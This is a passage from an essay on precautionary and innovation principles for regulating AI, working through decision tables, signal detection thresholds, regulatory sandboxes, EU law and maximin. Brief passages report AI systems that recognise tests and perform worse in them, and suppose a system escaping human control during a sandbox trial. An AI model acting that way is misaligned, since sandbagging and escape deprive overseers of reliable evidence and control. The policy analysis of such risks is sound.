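ITIF proposed replacing precaution with an innovation principle, which holds that most new technologies benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should make way for them and build guardrails "where necessary". The think tank recommended pilot programmes, rules for each sector, and the same standard of acceptable performance for AI as for humans.

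In this moderate form, the innovation principle is a presumption that evidence can overturn. It is fairly close to the weak precautionary principle, and a supporter of either could accept Pace. ITIF makes the gap look wider than it is by defining precaution as the demand that developers prove safety. It then also calls milder policies precautionary, including any that treat AI as too dangerous without strict regulation.

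The strongest form of the innovation principle permits an activity unless and until evidence shows that it will cause damage. This reverses Blackwelder's super-strong text, which would prevent an activity unless and until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Each rule sets a default and requires near certainty before anyone may depart from it. In the decision table, the innovation rule requires Race because nobody can prove in advance that AI is dangerous, and it would still require Race if the −1,000 were −1,000,000. With loss of control, the required evidence might not appear until the harm occurs.

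This position is also self-defeating. Its supporters would permit AI because a prohibition might destroy enormous benefits, but an AI catastrophe would destroy the same benefits and kill the people who would have enjoyed them. The position leaves out one side of the decision, so anyone who rejects super-strong precaution for that flaw has the same reason to reject this position.

Supporters of precaution deny that it hinders innovation. According to the OECD, they argue that new technologies need precaution, especially early on, because it provides procedures and standards for assessing and controlling risk.

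### A fourth column in the decision table

The original decision table favours precaution in one respect, since Ban yields zero whatever AI turns out to be like. According to the self-defeat argument, a ban is never that safe. AI might turn out to be safe, and another catastrophe might strike that only advanced AI would avert, such as a pandemic that spreads too fast for anyone to develop a vaccine by existing methods.

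| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous unless paced | AI is dangerous however it is built | Another catastrophe strikes that only advanced AI would avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |
| **Pace** | 80 | 80 | −1,000 | 80 |
| **Ban** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Every option now has a worst case of −1,000. The super-strong text required Ban on the original table. But nobody can show that a ban will do no damage either, so if imposing a ban counts as an activity, the text forbids that too. The strong text places the burden of proof on an activity's proponents, so on the same reading, proponents of a ban would also bear a burden of proof.

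The new column assumes that the technology arrives in time under Pace. If the pandemic came during the years that pacing adds, Pace would also end at −1,000 in that column, and only Race would avoid the loss. But the argument counts much more heavily against Ban, because the delay under Ban has no end, while the delay under Pace is limited.

### Replies that keep the principle strong

One way to break the tie is to hold that doing harm is worse than failing to do good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a government's duty not to harm its people overrides its weaker duty to benefit them. A ban that prevents the development of a vaccine would then be less bad than an AI disaster. Steel objects that regulating is a government action, so the deaths a regulation causes are harms, not omissions. Protecting the public from a company's product falls under the weaker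 duty to benefit people. Applied consistently, the distinction gives governments a reason not to regulate AI developers, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On this reading, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs also help resistant bacteria spread. Steel sees no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision, and the same objection applies to AI. A government that considered only loss of control would avoid the contradiction by ignoring the risks of regulation, which is the kind of selective attention that Sunstein criticizes.

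Thresholds for the seriousness and plausibility of harm are a better way to avoid the contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most precautionary principles apply only to serious harm, so higher prices and fewer consumer choices would not count against regulation. A plausibility threshold also rules out Manson's far-fetched counter-scenarios. If only one side of a decision passes both thresholds, a strong principle can forbid that side without contradiction and without weighing the downsides of forbidding it. Steel notes that the contradiction returns when both sides pass.

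AI seems to be one of these difficult cases. Pandemics are plausible, and AI already helps to design vaccines. The fourth column's doubtful assumption is that *only* advanced AI would avert the disaster, but the third column also depends on systems that nobody has built. A threshold that excluded the fourth column for that reason would probably also exclude the third and so remove the case for Ban.

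Steel offers two tests in place of a fixed threshold. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* favours less costly precautions among those that pass. Together they make up his account of proportionality, the idea that a response should match the plausibility and severity of the threat.

The crudest version of the precautionary principle bans any activity that might lead to catastrophe. It fails because a ban might lead to catastrophe too. *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* (Boyer, 2019) describes one version that Steel favours, under which an activity should be phased out or significantly restricted if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

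Suppose that loss of control meets this standard. Ban is consistent only if no comparable mechanism leads from a ban to a catastrophe, and the fourth column or a war over enforcement might be one. Pace passes this test more easily, since it is hard to describe how safety duties alone would cause a disaster. If both policies pass, Pace wins on efficiency, because it gives up 20 when AI is safe and Ban gives up 100. But if the third column is also plausible, Pace leaves a route to catastrophe open, so the version of the principle that justified restricting AI counts against Pace too. That leaves only Ban, which still has to pass the consistency test.

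These tests rescue a strong principle, because a precaution that passes them needs no prior proof that its benefits exceed its costs. But sometimes no precaution passes, and the principle then justifies nothing. Boyer adds that people applying Steel's proposal must still choose the harm, the standard of evidence and the remedy, and that their values will affect the choice. Someone who already wanted a ban could look for a standard of evidence that admits loss of control and excludes the fourth column.

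In a later paper, *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle* (2009), Clarke examines a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner to restrict precaution to a form of maximin. He accepts that it removes the contradiction but finds that it covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. According to Steel, Gardiner requires, among other things, that the precaution sacrifice little and be sure to avoid catastrophe. A ban on AI would meet neither condition, because it would sacrifice a great deal and, in the fourth column, ends in catastrophe.

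### Ranking catastrophes by likelihood

A strong principle could also settle a conflict between two plausible catastrophes by choosing the option less likely to end in one, however large the benefits it gives up. If the third column is clearly more likely than the fourth, this rule requires Ban instead of Pace. Applying the rule takes only a ranking of the likelihoods, not exact probabilities.

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that such a rule is incompatible with rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the proof and replies to it. Peterson's rule applies when the two catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other. He shows that the rule contradicts three further conditions taken together:

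- *Total order*: the decision-maker can rank all the options without going round in a circle.
- *Dominance*: an option that does at least as well as another in every state of the world is never ranked below it.
- *Archimedes*: if good outcomes become less likely relative to slightly worse ones, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.

The decision table can illustrate the last condition. Moving 54 percentage points of probability from an outcome of 100 to one of 80 lowers the expected value by 10.8, which cancels out the gain from moving one percentage point from −1,000 to 80.

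Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the proof but rejects some of its premises. The proof assumes that the decision-maker can list every outcome, while many writers consider precaution most necessary when nobody can, as with the chemicals that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Peterson's rule also compares only the most likely catastrophe of each option, so it could rank an option with ten fairly likely catastrophes above one with a single, somewhat more likely catastrophe. Finally, Boyer-Kassem objects to the Archimedean condition because people who call an outcome catastrophic mean that ordinary gains and losses cannot offset it, so they have no reason to accept an exchange rate between the two.

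This last objection preserves a very strong principle. But if ordinary benefits can never offset a greater chance of catastrophe, governments would have to give up everything AI offers whenever a ban made catastrophe sufficiently less likely. Many people who worry about AI would find that harder to accept than the idea that enough benefit can offset a given increase in risk.

### Replies that weigh one harm against another

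Supporters of precaution often answer that the risks of regulating and of not regulating are unequal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Sunstein's argument assumes these risks are evenly balanced, whereas past cases suggest that they usually differ. They might differ in size, reversibility or the evidence for them.

Reversibility looks like the most promising difference for AI, because governments can lift a ban and nobody can undo extinction, but bans are less reversible in practice than they seem. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Lifting a ban on AI could also be dangerous, since developers might use all the computing power that had become available in the meantime and produce a sudden jump in capability. For the fourth column, governments could lift the ban when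 the other catastrophe approached, but only with enough warning to build the technology to avert it. They might have decades of warning for an asteroid, but not for a pandemic.

Differences in evidence matter in proportion to the stakes, and assigning probabilities to the columns of the decision table can show how much. With the original three columns, Ban has a better average result than Pace once the probability of the third column exceeds about 7.4 percent. That threshold rises to about 12 percent if the fourth column has a probability of 5 percent, and to about 16.7 percent if it has a probability of 10 percent. The fourth column therefore raises the probability of an AI catastrophe needed to justify a ban but, contrary to the self-defeat argument, does not cancel the case for one.

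Comparisons like this remove the paralysis entirely, but they also abandon the strong principle. No action is forbidden merely because it might cause grave harm, and a different estimate would favor Pace or Race. Only the weak principle remains, that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying precautions.

Druzin and colleagues answer McGinnis and ITIF by distinguishing cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a goal already chosen, such as a low risk of extinction, while cost-benefit analysis is used to judge whether the goal is worth the cost. They argue that international law requires only cost-effectiveness. The European Commission stated in its 2000 guidance that proportionality cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis, and a European Union court has told authorities to put health, safety and the environment ahead of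 economic interests.

This is a good answer to the complaint that regulation costs money, although Sunstein notes that the European guidance also calls for officials to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, so it is less one-sided than it sounds. The answer doesn't help with the fourth column, because a preventable pandemic is not an economic interest. A government that puts safety before money still has to decide which threat to safety comes first. The answer also rests on a condition taken from the Rio text, so it defends only the weak principle.

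## The weak principle as a rule for weighing two kinds of error

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper from Lancaster University's economics department, treats the weak precautionary principle as a way to reconcile precaution with innovation. A regulator can make two mistakes. A false positive is taking precautions against something harmless, and a false negative is failing to take them against something harmful. If false negatives are much worse, it makes sense to take precautions without waiting for better evidence, as the Rio text recommends. If false positives are much worse, it makes sense to let the innovation go ahead, also without waiting. Kaivanto argues that weak precaution and a mild innovation principle are compatible because both follow from weighing these two errors.

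### Evidence as a noisy signal

The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar. A regulator cannot directly observe whether a technology is harmful, so it relies on a signal, a number that summarises the evidence. The signal might be a score on a safety test, with higher scores suggesting more danger. Because the signal is noisy, a harmless technology sometimes scores high and a harmful one sometimes scores low.

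In the simplest version, the scores of harmless technologies follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and the scores of harmful ones follow a bell curve with an average of d′ (read "d prime"). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance d′, called the *discriminability*, measures how well current science can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the test is no better than tossing a coin. A harmful technology outscores a harmless one about 76 percent of the time if d′ is 1, and about 98 percent of the time if d′ is 3.

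The regulator chooses a cutoff, x*, and takes precaution when the signal exceeds it. A low cutoff produces many false positives, and a high cutoff produces many false negatives. To find the best one, let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, compared with correctly leaving a harmless technology alone, and let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, compared with correctly taking precaution. After seeing a signal x, the regulator does better to take precaution if

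P(harmful given x) × C_FN > P(harmless given x) × C_FP.

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as requiring that the signal be sufficiently more likely to come from a harmful technology than from a harmless one. For the two bell curves, that likelihood ratio is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the cutoff:

x* = (1/d′) × [ln(C_FP / C_FN) + ln(P(harmless) / P(harmful)) + d′²/2]

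The cutoff falls, and precaution becomes more frequent, when false negatives become more costly or harmful technologies more common.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before any testing, a technology has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and that d′ is 1. (Whether anyone can know that chance for AI is disputed.) The cutoff then depends only on how many times worse one kind of error is than the other.

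| Cost of a false positive to cost of a false negative | Cutoff x* | Chance of stopping a harmless technology | Chance of stopping a harmful technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | −3.46 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 to 100 | −1.16 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 to 10 | 1.14 | 13% | 44% |
| 1 to 1 | 3.44 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

At 1 to 1,000, precaution is the better choice once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1 percent. The technology starts at 5 percent, so the regulator takes precaution unless the signal is extraordinarily reassuring. At 1 to 1, the threshold is 50 percent. Very few signals could raise the probability that far from 5 percent, so the technology almost always goes ahead.

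At 1 to 10, the threshold is about 9 percent, and the decision depends on the evidence. More than half of harmful technologies get through. A lower cutoff would catch more of them, but harmless technologies outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so it would also stop many harmless ones for each extra harmful one it caught. At a ratio of 1 to 10, the harm prevented would not justify stopping that many harmless technologies.

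### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto divides the results into three zones named after traffic-light colors. In the red zone, almost any signal that current science could produce would exceed the cutoff, so the regulator should take precautions now. In the green zone, almost no signal would exceed it, so the regulator should let the technology proceed now. In the amber zone between them, the regulator should wait and monitor because the evidence could still change the decision.

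This gives the Rio text's ban on postponement a fairly exact meaning. In the red zone, waiting for the next study is pointless because its result would almost certainly not change the decision. For the same reason, it is pointless in the green zone to demand that developers wait for further study of the risk.

The boundaries depend on how small a chance of a surprising result the regulator will ignore. Kaivanto's charts use a tolerance well under 1 percent. At that tolerance, red would begin in the worked example when a false negative costs about 440 times as much as a false positive. Green would begin when a false positive costs about 1.2 times as much as a false negative, so the last row of the table is still just inside amber. A red light therefore requires both a serious risk of harm and a false negative that costs far more than a false positive.

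When d′ is 0, the signal carries no information, so the amber zone disappears and the regulator can only compare the expected losses from the two errors. With a 5 percent chance of harm, precaution is the better choice if a false negative is more than 19 times as bad as a false positive. Someone who puts the ratio at 18 should always let the technology go ahead, and someone who puts it at 20 should always stop it. They hold nearly the same values but favor opposite policies, and no study could resolve their disagreement.

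Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who distrust scientists may treat d′ as 0 even when the science is good. If they also distrust regulators, they rely on their own group's estimate of the costs, and each interest group reaches a firm conclusion that evidence cannot change. Something similar may be happening with AI, although the opposing groups also disagree about how likely harm is, so they would be divided even if they agreed on the costs.

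### Which precaution, and at what cost

How bad each mistake is depends on the precaution, so Kaivanto argues that we must name a particular measure before we can decide whether precaution is warranted. To see why in the decision table, we can leave out the column in which AI is dangerous however it is built, and assume again that AI has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and that d′ is 1.

Choosing Ban over Race loses 100 if AI is safe and gains 1,000 if it is dangerous unless paced. This matches the 1 to 10 row of the worked example, so governments would ban safe AI 13 percent of the time and dangerous AI 44 percent of the time. Choosing Pace over Race loses 20 if AI is safe and gains 1,080 if it is dangerous, a ratio of 1 to 54. The cutoff falls to about −0.54, and governments would pace safe AI 71 percent of the time and dangerous AI 94 percent of the time. A signal of 0.5, for example,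 would justify Pace but not Ban.

Both policies are in the amber zone. "Wait and monitor" is a slightly misleading name for that zone, because governments must have some policy while they wait. If they had no evidence beyond the 5 percent, they should adopt Pace, because its expected saving of 54 (5 percent of 1,080) would exceed its expected cost of 19 (95 percent of 20). They should not adopt Ban, because its expected saving of 50 would be less than its expected cost of 95.

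If several measures pass this kind of test, Kaivanto would choose the one with the largest net benefit.

The costs of a precaution must include any new dangers it creates. When countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes. Some proved toxic in animal tests, and some contributed to global warming. The substitutes could also cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. In Kaivanto's model, such side effects raise the cost of a false positive and reduce the advantage of a correct precaution, which makes a red light less likely.

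The self-defeat argument fits into the model in the same way. Suppose that in one in twenty cases where AI is safe, another catastrophe strikes that only advanced AI would have prevented. The average loss from wrongly banning AI then rises from 100 to 150. The cutoff for Ban rises from 1.14 to about 1.55, and the chance of banning a dangerous AI falls from 44 to 29 percent. As before, this weakens the case for a ban but does not eliminate it.

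Irreversibility also favours precaution. If science is improving, a regulator who waits can decide later with a larger d′. Wrongly permitting something irreversible destroys that opportunity, and Kaivanto counts the loss as part of the harm of a false negative. The idea goes back to work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in 1974 on whether to develop wilderness. People who preserve wilderness now can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. The idea fits AI less well, because a ban might keep the decision open but delay the evidence that would improve it.

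### Values that admit no trade-off

Psychologists use the term *protected values* for values that people refuse to trade for any amount of anything else. Someone who values every species this way would accept no economic gain as compensation for an extinction. In the formula, C_FN is then infinite and the cutoff is minus infinity, so the regulator takes precautions whatever the signal. If C_FP is infinite instead, the cutoff is plus infinity and innovation always goes ahead.

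Kaivanto sees values of this kind behind the strong and super-strong precautionary principles and the strongest form of the innovation principle. These values fall outside the model, which requires every loss to be finite, so that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another. Strong precaution and strong innovation therefore remain incompatible, and the model reconciles precaution with innovation only for people who already accept trade-offs.

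That leaves out much of the argument over AI. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, and Boyer-Kassem denies that ordinary benefits must be tradable against catastrophe at some rate. Kaivanto rejects infinite losses because they conflict with standard decision theory, but whether that conflict counts against them is one of the points in dispute. Supporters of strong precaution who regard extinction as an enormous but finite loss can use the model, and it may well give them a red light. They would have to accept that a low enough probability, or a burdensome enough precaution, could change the answer.

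### The evidence dilemma

For AI, both the evidence and the costs keep changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma". The abilities of AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks.

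Although waiting too long is a false negative, a government can act too early without making a false positive. It may be right that AI is dangerous but choose a measure that does nothing about it, as Pace does in the right-hand column of the decision table. The model can represent this case by setting C_FN to zero, because a useless precaution prevents no harm even when the danger is real. The measure is then no longer justified under the formula. But this requires knowing that the measure is useless, and evidence about safeguards is also slow to arrive.

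Several of the difficulties that Bengio and colleagues describe keep d′ low. Many tests don't measure what their designers intended, because a model can find shortcuts to the right answer. Test results before release are also a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. Developers also keep much of what they know about training and internal testing to themselves.

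Some AI systems can now tell when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. This is a more serious problem than ordinary noise. If dangerous systems behave like safe ones during testing, the two groups' average scores move closer together, and more tests of the same kind will not separate them.

Better evidence would help both sides. In the worked example with costs of 1 to 10, raising d′ from 1 to 3 would reduce the chance of stopping a harmless technology from 13 to 4 percent and increase the chance of stopping a harmful one from 44 to 90 percent. With costs of 1 to 1,000, the same change would mean the regulator stops a harmless technology 43 percent of the time instead of nearly always, while still stopping 99.8 percent of harmful ones. So even someone who cares mainly about innovation has a reason to support rules that make developers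 disclose what they know.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, calls on policymakers to set up reporting systems through which leading developers would supply such evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures of this kind, including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge how useful these measures are.

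### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product on real users for a limited time, often about six months, while a regulator watches. The regulator may suspend some rules during the test. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and by 2024 a database at the Centre for Competition Policy listed 142 sandboxes in operation worldwide. Most early sandboxes were for financial technology. In May 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI products that count as medical devices.

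Kaivanto uses the signal detection model to explain the appeal of sandboxes. A diagnostic program released to an entire health service might do so much damage that a false negative would be 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. If a few hundred patients try it under supervision, the possible damage is much smaller, and the ratio might be closer to 10. The decision moves from red to amber, where evidence can affect it. The trial provides that evidence, raising d′ and improving the estimates of how bad each error would be. After the trial, the regulator can stop the product, approve it or ask for changes.

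This works if the regulator can list what the product might do, as it roughly can for a diagnostic program. But a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, has an open-ended range of uses. Careless users may misuse it, malicious users may combine it with other tools in ways that no one anticipated in trials, and copies can easily cross borders. The regulator cannot list all the possible harms or the measures that might prevent them, so it has no C_FP or C_FN to put into the formula. Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes suit specific applications of these models but not the models themselves.

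A small trial limits the damage only if the damage depends on how many people use the system. A system capable of escaping human control might do so during a test with a handful of users, and in that case the sandbox would not have moved the decision out of the red zone.

Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, are more optimistic about regulation and innovation in general. They cite sandboxes and real-world testing under the European Union's AI Act as evidence that regulation can act early enough to prevent harm while staying flexible enough to support innovation. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* is more guarded, citing cases where regulators overcame the tension "at least to a certain extent". That caution seems about right for AI, since sandboxes work best for the applications that least worry advocates of strong precaution.

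### A European law in the weak form

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act in ways that closely fit the weak principle. Each member state will have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than originally planned, to get at least one national AI sandbox running. The European Commission's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for certain systems built on general-purpose models, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model.

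That option will test Kaivanto's limit. It covers systems, not the models themselves, so the theory would suit an application with a narrow purpose. But some systems built on these models are general assistants with almost as many uses as the model, and anyone running a trial of one would face the same open-ended list of harms.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Few people would object to this aim, but the law still limits the burden on developers. They may still build systems that can generate images, but may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make the forbidden material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce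 the likelihood of misuse, whereas a super-strong rule would have required evidence that no misuse would occur.

The same law postpones duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities are not ready, and that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs too much. The delay satisfies the Rio text because the excuse for it is cost, not scientific uncertainty, which shows how much the weak principle permits. If companies use a harmful hiring program in the meantime, that is a false negative that the delay made more likely. The law's preamble does not provide the figures needed to judge whether the savings justify that risk.

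### Is the weak principle a truism?

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, agrees with the weak principle but thinks it has little content. He notes that regulating low-level exposure to a carcinogen might be justified even if nobody can establish the link to disease beyond dispute.

The 1998 poll on global warming showed that some people reject the rule. Druzin and colleagues accuse opponents of AI regulation of rejecting it too, by using scientific uncertainty to ignore calls for urgent action on the threat to human existence. If that is true of even some opponents, the weak principle rules out an argument that people actually use.

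Kaivanto gives a more interesting reply, based on a scientific convention. In many disciplines, researchers report an effect only if a result at least as strong would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. They use the same threshold whether the possible harm is mild skin irritation or a catastrophe. In the worked example, this convention sets the cutoff at about 1.64, and a regulator who waited for a statistically significant result would miss 74 percent of harmful technologies. The convention may be reasonable for a journal, which mainly needs to avoid publishing false discoveries, but it makes no sense for policy when false negatives do much more harm than false positives.

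Kaivanto therefore describes the weak principle as a *patch*, like a software fix, that corrects for the mismatch between scientific conventions and the needs of policy. If scientists always reported how probable a harm was, and policymakers combined that probability with how bad each mistake would be, nobody would need the principle.

This answers the charge of triviality, though the charge is partly right. The principle is useful because people reason badly about evidence, but it only rules out that bad reasoning. It doesn't determine how much precaution to take. The model does, but its answer depends on the costs and probabilities that someone enters. Readers who want more direction from the principle itself may prefer the strong version, which Sachs (2011) defends as a source of practical guidance, using the regulation of toxic chemicals in the United States as the example.

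### Cost-benefit analysis again

The other objection, which comes mainly from supporters of precaution, is that the weak principle amounts to adding up expected costs. Many of these supporters wanted to replace cost-benefit analysis, and if the objection is right, they seem to have kept the name "precaution" but accepted the method they opposed. In 2010, while BP was failing to stop its oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico, the Center for Progressive Reform complained that cost-benefit analysis assumes that technology can reverse every harm and that science can supply all the necessary data. Sunstein, from the other side, also presents precaution and cost-benefit analysis as rivals. Clarke, however, considers weak versions of the principle "not importantly different" from cost-benefit analysis.

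Kaivanto accepts this almost entirely, and reads "cost-effective" in the Rio text as requiring that benefits exceed costs. Druzin and colleagues prefer a narrower reading, in which it means the cheapest way to reach a chosen goal. Kaivanto thinks this reading also makes hidden assumptions, namely that each additional unit of safety is worth the same amount however much safety people already have, and worth the same to everyone.

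*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that a cost-benefit test can sometimes favour precaution, despite the common criticism that precaution fails the test because it gives up too much of what new technology offers. Its reason is that AI is closely connected with other systems, so a failure in one place may spread to others. An analyst who counted only the first failure would then set C_FN too low. Including the later failures would improve the analyst's argument, but they are hard to predict, so the estimate of C_FN would be less certain.

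The model answers the Center for Progressive Reform's complaint about irreversible harm fairly well, by giving such harm a high cost and adding the value of keeping options open. It has no comparable answer to the complaint about missing data. Kaivanto admits that opposing interest groups would contest the costs, the quality of the evidence and the regulator's tolerance for surprises, and the formula also requires a probability of harm. A weak principle is a form of cost-benefit analysis when those numbers are available. Otherwise it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and anyone who wants a decision has to find a rule that works without probabilities.

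## Maximin: choosing by the worst case

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the best-known rule of that kind. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in 1950. People who say we must prepare for the worst because nobody knows the odds are often using maximin without naming it.

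### The rule on the decision table

Write w(c, s) for the value of option c in state s, which is one cell of the decision table. For each option, find the lowest value in its row. Then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, maximin picks the c that solves

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ].

In the original table with three columns, the worst cases are −1,000 for Race, −1,000 for Pace and 0 for Ban, so maximin picks Ban. It would do so however large the benefits were, because it uses only the lowest number in each row. Blackwelder's super-strong text also prohibits regardless of the benefits, but it allows evidence of safety to lift the prohibition. Under maximin, evidence changes the answer only if it removes a column.

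Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who has no idea how much worse extinction is than losing the benefits of AI can still apply it. Its drawback is that it ignores how large the differences between outcomes are. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

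Maximin's choice therefore depends heavily on which columns are in the table. If we remove the column in which AI is dangerous however it is built, the worst cases become −1,000 for Race, 80 for Pace and 0 for Ban, and maximin picks Pace. In that smaller table Pace also *dominates* Ban, meaning it does at least as well in every state and better in some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, so almost any rule would exclude Ban.

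If we instead add the fourth column, in which only advanced AI would avert another catastrophe, all three policies have a worst case of −1,000, so maximin ranks them equally. Maximin would select Ban if that catastrophe were worth −999 and rule out only Ban if it were worth −1,001, but nobody can compare two disasters that finely.

A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. Those are −1,000 for Race, 80 for Pace and 0 for Ban, so leximin picks Pace.

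Another approach is to let a column count partly. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) lets a state belong on the list to a degree, and uses the idea to analyse choices between a well-understood option and one open to unpleasant surprises. In a crude version for our table, we could give the fourth column half weight by halving its losses. Ban's worst case would then be −500, and maximin would pick Ban again. But a degree of membership plays much the same role as a probability, and people who can't agree on probabilities may not agree on degrees of membership either.

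### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous outside statistics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls argued that they should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their position. But he did not recommend maximin for most decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out three conditions that he thought made it rational:

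1. There is no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The choosers care relatively little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and they can live with that minimum.
3. The other options have outcomes that the choosers could not accept.

Rawls's imagined choice also happens only once, and nobody can renegotiate it or recoup a loss afterwards. Without such special circumstances, maximin can be absurd, as Rawls showed with a lottery. One ticket pays either nothing or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, following maximin means giving up a possible 1,000 for a guaranteed 0.001. Even then, the guaranteed 0.001 would be the better choice for someone who needed exactly that much to stay alive.

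Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, you choose between an option that will either give you $100 or get you shot and an option that will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second, since being shot is much worse than a slap. The first might be better if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that the second would almost certainly bring the slap. But if you know nothing about the chances, risking your life for an extra $50 looks foolish.

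Gardiner's principle is that we should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. He adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters. Buying insurance is his everyday example. He also argues that climate change meets the conditions, because its harms are hard to predict and may be catastrophic, while the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. On this view, people who disagree about climate policy can agree on the principle and disagree about whether its conditions hold.

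The fourth condition still requires some judgment of probability. As Sunstein points out in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging it extremely unlikely. Gardiner's principle therefore suits someone who can tell a credible threat from a fantastic one but can't estimate probabilities more precisely than that.

Another criticism is that no single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that they match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. The same is probably true of AI safety, where testing a model and being able to shut it down are both precautions, but neither is a stronger version of the other.

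### Testing AI against the conditions

The first condition plausibly holds for AI. Sunstein asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Others deny that such uncertainty is real, or think it is rare. But the condition may matter less than it seems, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later gave it only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two. If he was right, someone could believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1 and 10 percent and still reasonably refuse to take that risk for a small gain.

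The third condition looks the easiest to meet. Extinction is unacceptable if any outcome is, and both Race and Pace might lead to it. Druzin and colleagues apply Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle to AI for the same reason.

But the condition requires that the option maximin picks avoid the unacceptable outcome, and a ban may not. In the fourth column, it leads to a different catastrophe. Countries can also evade it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers governments deciding whether to sign a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Among the risks of signing, it lists being left behind by countries that stay out of the treaty or break it. If one of those countries built a system that escaped control, people in the signatory countries would die too. Unless the ban holds everywhere, as the table assumes,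 it guarantees no minimum, so Rawls's second condition does not apply.

Even with a perfect ban, the second condition is the hardest to meet. The same treaty analysis lists the economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits that a country would risk giving up. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Arden Rowell complains that policymakers have a growing literature on catastrophes but none on the "miracles" that a new technology might bring, such as a cure for cancer. A patient who would die without that cure does not regard it as a small gain above an acceptable minimum, so it is not comparable to Gardiner's extra $50. His climate argument doesn't apply to AI either, because it depends on the cost of precaution being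 manageable.

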